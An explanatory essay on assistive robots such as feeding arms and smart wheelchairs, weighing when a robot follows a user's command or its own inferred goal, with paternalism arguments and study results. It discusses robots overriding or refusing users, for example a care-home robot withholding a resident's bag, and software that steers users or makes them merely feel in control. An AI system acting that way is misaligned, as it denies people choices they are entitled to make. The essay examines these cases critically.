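A robot can also use what it learns about users to influence them. Javdani and colleagues describe work by Nikolaidis and colleagues in which a robot learns how readily a person adopts its plan and uses this to steer them towards goals with a higher reward. If the objective includes only speed, such a robot could take the most control from the people who most readily adopt its plan.

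Monitoring the sense of agency during use might reveal a problem before the user gives up. The disagreement angle is one candidate measure, but Collier and colleagues knew of no established method for estimating agency in real time. They also cite earlier work that used the angle between the user's and the robot's commands to set α separately for each direction of movement. A user who objects only to how fast the fork rises could then get less help with height but the same help with aiming.

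A measure of agency is safer to use as a warning than as an objective for the robot to maximise, because the software might learn to make users feel more in control without giving them more control.

The robot could check whether a user still accepts its help willingly by occasionally offering her a movement it usually makes for her. She could steer it herself or ask the robot to carry on. If she takes over whenever she gets the chance, she probably wasn't consenting earlier when she didn't resist. Each offer interrupts her meal, so she should also be able to turn the offers off.

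## When should a robot follow the command rather than the inferred goal?

Even if a robot's objective heavily penalizes overriding the user, the software still has to choose between her command and the inferred goal when they conflict. The right choice depends on why they conflict. She may have given the command by mistake, wanted something the software doesn't account for, or chosen something the software predicts will harm her.

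### Three reasons for the same push

Suppose a user is steering the robot's hand towards a glass of water, and the software has inferred this goal. She then pushes left, away from the glass. Her hand may have jerked. She may want the phone instead, or want the arm moved so she can see her daughter. Or she may be reaching for a mug of coffee that the robot's sensors measure at 80 °C.

| Why the command and the inferred goal differ | What correcting the command does | What the robot should do |
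|---|---|---|
| Her hand slipped on the way to the glass | Carries out what she was trying to do | Smooth out the slip |
| She changed her mind, or wants something the software doesn't model | Replaces her goal with an old or incomplete guess | Follow the command |
| She wants the coffee, and the software predicts a burn | Stops her from getting what she wants | Warn her, then follow the command if the risk is only hers |

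A robot that corrects a user's slip is doing what she wants, because she would agree to the correction if asked. She would object if the robot correctly inferred that she wanted coffee and then kept it from her.

Software that scores actions by their expected result can easily fail to distinguish a jerk of the hand from a wish for hot coffee, because both lower the score. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) similarly groups suboptimal and unsafe commands together when discussing a wheelchair that blends its own goals with the user's.

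A robot can recognise a user's slips most easily when someone has told it the task. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a handheld robot that helps a person lay red and black tiles in a set pattern. The person chooses the order, but if she tries to pick up one black tile too many, the robot declines and gestures towards the right tile. At home, a robot has no such pattern to check the user's commands against.

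### Why inference can beat obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed this choice mathematically. In their model, a person knows what she values and gives the robot an order at each step. The robot wants the same outcome but has to learn her preferences from her orders, and it may carry out a different action. She makes mistakes, though costly ones are rarer:

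probability of an order ∝ exp(value of the action / β)

The larger β is, the more often she makes mistakes. Suppose she can order strawberry or melon, and strawberry is worth 2 points more to her. She orders strawberry 88% of the time when β = 1, and 73% of the time when β = 2.

An obedient robot carries out all her mistaken orders, but a robot that infers her preferences can use her earlier orders to recognise some of the mistakes. Suppose the software considers only two possibilities, that she prefers strawberry by 2 points or melon by 2 points, and starts with even odds. With β = 2, each order multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in favour of the fruit she ordered. If she orders strawberry four times and then melon, the odds are about 20 to 1 that she prefers strawberry, so the robot brings another strawberry.

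Milli and colleagues proved that if the model is right, the best robot that acts on inferred goals never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two behave the same only if the person never errs. The more she errs, the more the goal-inferring robot can eventually gain over an obedient one, but it learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

As the robot learns, it obeys less, and in the long run it follows an order only if the order is the best available action. A user might therefore find that her robot ignores her orders more often after a year than it did in the first week. Under the model, this counts as an improvement, because having an order followed has no value in itself.

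### What the model leaves out

The user may have ordered melon because she had eaten enough strawberries. The software scored the kind of fruit but not how much of it she had already eaten, so it treated a sensible order as a mistake. The model also treats preferences as fixed, so it can't represent a change of mind.

In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed the always-obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few, and erring on the side of obedience for now.

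A small calculation shows how few omissions it takes. Suppose the user's commands are right 85% of the time. The robot's inferences are right 92% of the time when her goal is in the model and never when it isn't. If m is the share of her goals outside the model, the two are equally accurate when

0.92 × (1 − m) = 0.85

This gives m = 7.6%, or about one goal in 13. If 5% of her goals lie outside the model, inference is right 87.4% of the time, which is still more often than obedience. At 10%, inference is right only 82.8% of the time, and the robot should follow her command.

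The 7.6% threshold may be too high, because the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a robot's mistake bothers the user twice as much as her own, the robot should follow her commands even when its model includes every goal, because its 8% error rate then counts as 16%, compared with 15% for hers.

The robot would do better still if it could detect when a goal was missing from its model and obey only then, inferring the goal otherwise. It would be right 91.3% of the time with 10% of goals outside the model. Milli and colleagues tested an approximate version in simulation. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked whether the preferences in its model could explain each one. If it couldn't explain too many of them, it kept obeying. When features were missing from the model, this robot did better than one that always acted on its inferences, and it did just as well when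 none were missing.

Suppose the software allows for only two preferences, the largest possible bites or the smallest, and the user orders a medium one. Neither preference explains the order, so the test gives a warning. But it would miss the problem with the strawberries, because a liking for melon explains an order of melon. The simulated people's errors also followed the formula exactly, so we don't know how well the test would work with real users.

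The robot can also use repetition as a clue, since a user who keeps pushing left probably means it. If each command independently has a 15% chance of being a slip, the probability of three slips in a row is about 0.3%. The exception is a muscle spasm that holds the joystick to one side, because the commands are then not independent.

### Can the robot act for the user's own good?

Better inference can make the robot more certain that she wants the coffee, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should fetch it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2005) defines paternalism as interference with a person against their will, justified by a claim that they will be better off or protected from harm. Although refusing to fetch the coffee may seem like merely not helping, it works much like holding her back if she can't move her arms and has no other way to reach the mug.

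Soft paternalism allows interference only to make sure that a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. Later versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrate it with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If he speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, a soft paternalist would hold him back by force. By the same reasoning, the robot may pause and tell the user that the coffee is very hot.

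This argument could justify too much interference, since the robot could keep pausing on the grounds that she hasn't understood. The pause should therefore end once she has heard the warning and repeated the command, because soft paternalism doesn't permit the robot to interfere further.

Hard paternalism also allows interference with informed, voluntary choices. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) summarises the case for it: if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. He describes two liberal replies, that a policy of allowing such interference does more harm than good in the long run, and that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its results.

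The practical reply is strong against today's robots because their predictions have the same gaps as their models of preferences. A sensor can measure the coffee's temperature but not how much the user looks forward to drinking it. Better predictions would weaken this reply but not the appeal to autonomy. A defender of hard paternalism could answer that death or severe injury also destroys a person's later choices. That is a reason for stronger warnings and a more deliberate confirmation when the danger is grave, but it hardly applies to a hot drink.

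Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes people who are mistaken by their own standards from those who are mistaken only by someone else's. A user who hates burning her tongue but has forgotten that her coffee is fresh is mistaken by her own standards. If she likes it scalding, she is mistaken only by someone else's. A robot can correct the first mistake with a reminder, but to change her choice in the second case, it would have to impose its own standard on her.

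### The dignity of risk

Disabled people have particular reasons to distrust protection. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the title uses the standard term of its time), Perske (1972) argued that denying people with intellectual disabilities normal risks tends to harm their sense of dignity and their development. He also thought that removing all risk makes other people think less of them. A wheelchair that never lets its user scrape a door frame may similarly prevent her from learning to get through the door.

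Some accidents teach nothing, because the person doesn't recover from them. Perske's argument allows for this, since he asked for a "fair and prudent share" of risk. Scraping a door frame belongs in that share more clearly than falling down a flight of stairs. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* notes that the impulse to protect can sometimes be helpful, but it can also smother people.

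A user may insist on steering because she has never tried a good automatic mode, and she might choose differently if she knew more. That is a reason to let her try it and then accept her answer, rather than to override her.

A user with low expectations may say she doesn't mind having no control only because she is used to it. We can't fully rely on her answer, but if we dismiss it, we are again deciding for her. The designer can offer her more control for a week and then ask again. Low expectations tend to make people ask for too little control rather than too much, so they are a poor reason to refuse a user who asks for more.

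### Who can overrule a refusal?

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose rules for when a user may overrule a machine that has refused a command:

| Reason for the refusal | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It endangers the machine | In an emergency |
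| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

The robot would have to justify refusing a command, and the user would have to show that she has the authority to overrule it and accept liability. Danger to the user differs from danger to others because she can consent to a risk to herself but not on behalf of people nearby.

The paper doesn't apply this rule consistently. In one example, a blind man tells his robot guide dog to cross on a green light while a driver is running the red. Slavkovik and colleagues say that the man should have no power to insist, even though the main danger is to him. Soft paternalism can explain the exception. He doesn't know about the car, and there is no time to tell him, so his command isn't an informed choice to take the risk.

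Mirsky describes a general procedure based on how guide dogs work. The robot has constant aims, such as keeping the handler safe. It works out what the handler wants now and how he plans to get it, then checks whether the plan conflicts with those aims. If it does, the robot can propose an alternative, ask for clarification or override the command. For example, a requested turn may be safe in itself but lead to a crossing that the handler can't manage. The robot can suggest another route before he gets there, which is better than refusing at the kerb.

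This procedure works best when the user shares the robot's standing aims. Mirsky recommends starting with cases in which the robot's and the user's objectives fully agree, which leaves out users who understand the danger and want to go ahead. Mirsky also wants human designers to retain ultimate control, which protects against a faulty robot but doesn't give the user the final say.

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) applies similar steps in a care home. A resident called Mohammed asks a robot for his bag. The robot infers that he wants to smoke, refuses to fetch it and can explain that smoking isn't allowed there. A smoking ban can protect other residents, so the refusal isn't simply paternalism, but the robot is still withholding his bag because of a prediction about what he will do. It could instead bring the bag and remind him of the rule, since he might smoke somewhere else or only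 want his glasses.

It also has to be practical for the user to overrule a robot's refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues call for a structured dialogue when the user contests a refusal on ethical or legal grounds. For someone who spells out words with a sip-and-puff switch, a long dialogue could have the same effect as a refusal.

### A wheelchair at the edge of a drop

Kairy, Rushton and colleagues (2014) interviewed 12 powered wheelchair users for *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers' Perspectives*. These users had good reason to want some protection. They and four caregivers described accidents that included falls off a kerb, into a ditch and off a slope in a theatre. After watching a four-minute video of an intelligent wheelchair, participants asked whether it could detect holes and the edges of pavements. Some also wanted to choose which features to have.

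An emergency button lets the user overrule the robot only if she can press it in time. A 22-year-old man with muscular dystrophy feared he might be too slow to press one or let go of the joystick, so he welcomed a chair that reacts by itself. At 1.5 metres per second, a user who needs 2 seconds to react travels 3 metres before the brakes engage. If software reacts in 0.2 seconds, the chair travels only 30 cm. But a 25-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis trusted her own control of the chair more than its automatic reactions.

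Both could use a chair that stops automatically near an edge and then lets the driver continue. The driver needs the option to continue because false alarms would otherwise regularly leave them stranded. Suppose the software detects every drop but also stops the chair at 2% of safe surfaces, such as dark mats. If one approach in 500 leads to a real drop, 1,000 approaches produce two justified stops and about 20 false ones.

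The user should have to give a separate signal to continue, because she may still be pushing the joystick forward when the chair stops. The chair could then move slowly towards the edge. This lets her board a train by a ramp or look over a harbour wall, while a mistake with the joystick still only delays her for a moment.

A robot should obey a command to stop more readily than a command to go, since stopping usually leaves the user's options open and doesn't require the robot to guess her goal. But stopping isn't always safe. A wheelchair that stops halfway across a road leaves her in traffic, and a fork that stops in her mouth may hurt her if she coughs. For a feeding robot, the user could decide in advance whether "stop" means that the fork stays still or backs away.

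### Tremor and bystanders

A tremor makes a user's commands less reliable but doesn't make her wishes less clear. If only 60% of her commands are right, inference does better by the earlier calculation unless more than about 35% of her goals are missing from the robot's model. But a robot that stopped following her commands for this reason would also ignore her whenever she wanted one of the missing goals.

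Filtering the joystick signal can reduce the effect of a user's tremor without a list of possible goals, so it can't pull her towards the wrong one. If her hand shakes five times a second, averaging the signal over 0.4 seconds covers two full shakes and largely cancels them. A deliberate change of direction then takes up to 0.4 seconds to come through fully. That delay is tolerable when she is reaching for a cup but not when she wants to stop, so the stop command should bypass the filter.

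The case for refusing a command is strongest when the command endangers someone else, because the user's willingness to take risks doesn't justify putting others in danger. According to *Mechatronic Anti-Collision System for Electric Wheelchairs Based on 2D LiDAR Laser Scan*, an older person hit by a wheelchair may break a hip and even die of complications.

A wheelchair that refused every movement with any risk to others couldn't get through a crowd. Its sensors may also mistake a coat stand for a person, and under Slavkovik and colleagues' rule the user couldn't override the refusal. A very low speed limit near people would be a better default than a complete block. The user could still get past the coat stand, and a collision at that speed would do much less harm.

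### Cognitive impairment and the carer's limits

Whether a restriction takes away freedom depends partly on the alternative. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) reports that many institutions ban powered wheelchairs because they fear accidents. A resident there may be freer in a powered chair that sometimes overrides her commands than with no powered chair at all.

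One wheelchair system stops the chair in front of an obstacle and blocks only the directions that lead into it. If the user stays there for about two seconds, a voice suggests which way to turn. Two people with cognitive impairments, aged 62 and 69, completed the trials. With the system, both had fewer collisions, found driving less demanding and rated the chair as safer. They didn't finish the course faster, and one followed the spoken advice only 56% of the time.

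Both drove without the system first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The system also had no side or rear sensors and didn't prevent every collision. The trials therefore show that such a chair is promising for some people, but not that it is safe enough to replace a ban everywhere.

Cognitive impairment makes it more likely that a user doesn't know about a danger or has forgotten a warning, so a soft paternalist would intervene more often. But she may still be able to make a particular decision. A woman who forgets where the stairs are may still know that she wants to visit a friend on the other side of the building. Her wheelchair can remind her about the stairs every time and still take her there. If she can't understand the danger even with help, the case for blocking the stairs is much stronger, though not the case for choosing her destination.

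In practice, a carer may set these limits. One caregiver in Kairy and colleagues' study took over driving when the wheelchair user was too tired to steer well. That can be welcome help, but a carer may also limit the chair because she is anxious, short of time or afraid of blame. If only she can change the settings, she decides which risks the user takes.

If a user can make the decision herself, limits meant to protect her should require her agreement, and she should be able to see and change them. She could also set some in advance. For example, a man whose Parkinson's symptoms vary might agree on a good day that his wheelchair should stay below walking speed on bad days, and choose who can switch the limit on. The limit could switch off automatically the next morning so that he doesn't have to ask for his usual speed back.
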